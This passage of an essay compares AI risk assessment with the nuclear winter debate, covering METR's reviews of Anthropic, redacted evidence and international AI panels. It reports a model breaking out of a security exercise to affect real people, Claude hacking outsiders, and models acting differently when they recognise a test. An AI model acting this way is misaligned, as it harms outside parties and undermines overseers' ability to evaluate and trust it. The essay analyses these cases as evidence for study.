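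Claims also tend to lose their qualifications when they attract public attention, whoever makes them. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as the company developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. The summary omitted the limit to well-defined tasks, which is the point on which Kapoor and his co-authors disagree with the more alarming forecasts.

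### What tests can show

Sagan could say that nobody would test nuclear winter more than once, but anyone with access to an AI model can test the model thousands of times. Some tests have found the behaviour that safety researchers feared. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a security exercise that the British government's AI Security Institute set for a model called Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The incident was far from a takeover, but it makes Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's brief dismissal of "machine overlords" in 2024 look hasty.

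Observed behaviour still needs interpretation. The institute had switched on internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off, so the result does not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic and its critics could also watch the same agent and disagree about why it acted. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that faulty configuration, not misaligned goals, best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, and later retreated from that letter.

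Like the Kuwait fires, tests of AI models also provide better evidence about the early steps of a catastrophe than the late ones. A test can show that an agent will break out of an exercise, but not whether many agents could defeat a society that was trying to stop them. Unlike soot, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Evidence that the companies hold

Governments kept their target lists secret, but the physics of smoke was public, so outsiders could calculate the climate effects of a nuclear war themselves. Outsiders can test the AI models that companies release, but they cannot calculate what an unreleased model will do. Very few could afford to build a comparable one, so outsiders depend on what the company lets them see.

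METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show how much this matters. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. In its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that estimate for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. Examples missing from the public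 version led them to think Anthropic monitored its models less well than outsiders would suppose.

METR saw much more for its November study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI.

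Readers cannot check most of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That may be sincere, because faster rivals could add to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which purpose each one serves. METR could at least publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

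The redactions can change what the public believes even when no published statement is false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, which a reader of the public version would have had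 little reason to suspect.

The nuclear winter scientists withheld evidence too, when Sagan refused to release the transcript of the Cambridge meeting. This mattered less, because their critics could test the calculation without the transcript.

### Panels for AI

Two international bodies now assess AI somewhat as SCOPE and the National Academies assessed nuclear winter. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit in Britain in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contributed to its first full edition in January 2025. They review existing research and do not recommend particular policies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve as individuals and must produce a summary report every year. The panel covers only non-military AI, so its remit leaves out part of the harm,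 as the remit of the National Academies' review did by excluding fallout.

A yearly report suits AI risk better than a single report like the one due in 2027 from the UN's panel on nuclear war. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, describes the debates about AI as familiar in form, but says that people in AI safety might have less time to learn from them because some of the risks could develop much faster than climate change.

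Neither AI panel can make a company hand over its data. Both can describe what researchers agree on, but that agreement will rest on weaker evidence if the best evidence is in a company's private files. The National Academies' committee had members who could read classified work. In AI, it is mostly evaluators such as METR and government institutes that get similar access, on terms they negotiate with each company.

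AI's nearest equivalent to the model comparisons that the National Academies recommended is a pilot exercise that METR ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the exercise, which assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. A shared assessment makes it harder for one company to choose the test that favors it, and a panel could use such results without seeing the private files. But the exercise depended on the companies' willingness to take part.
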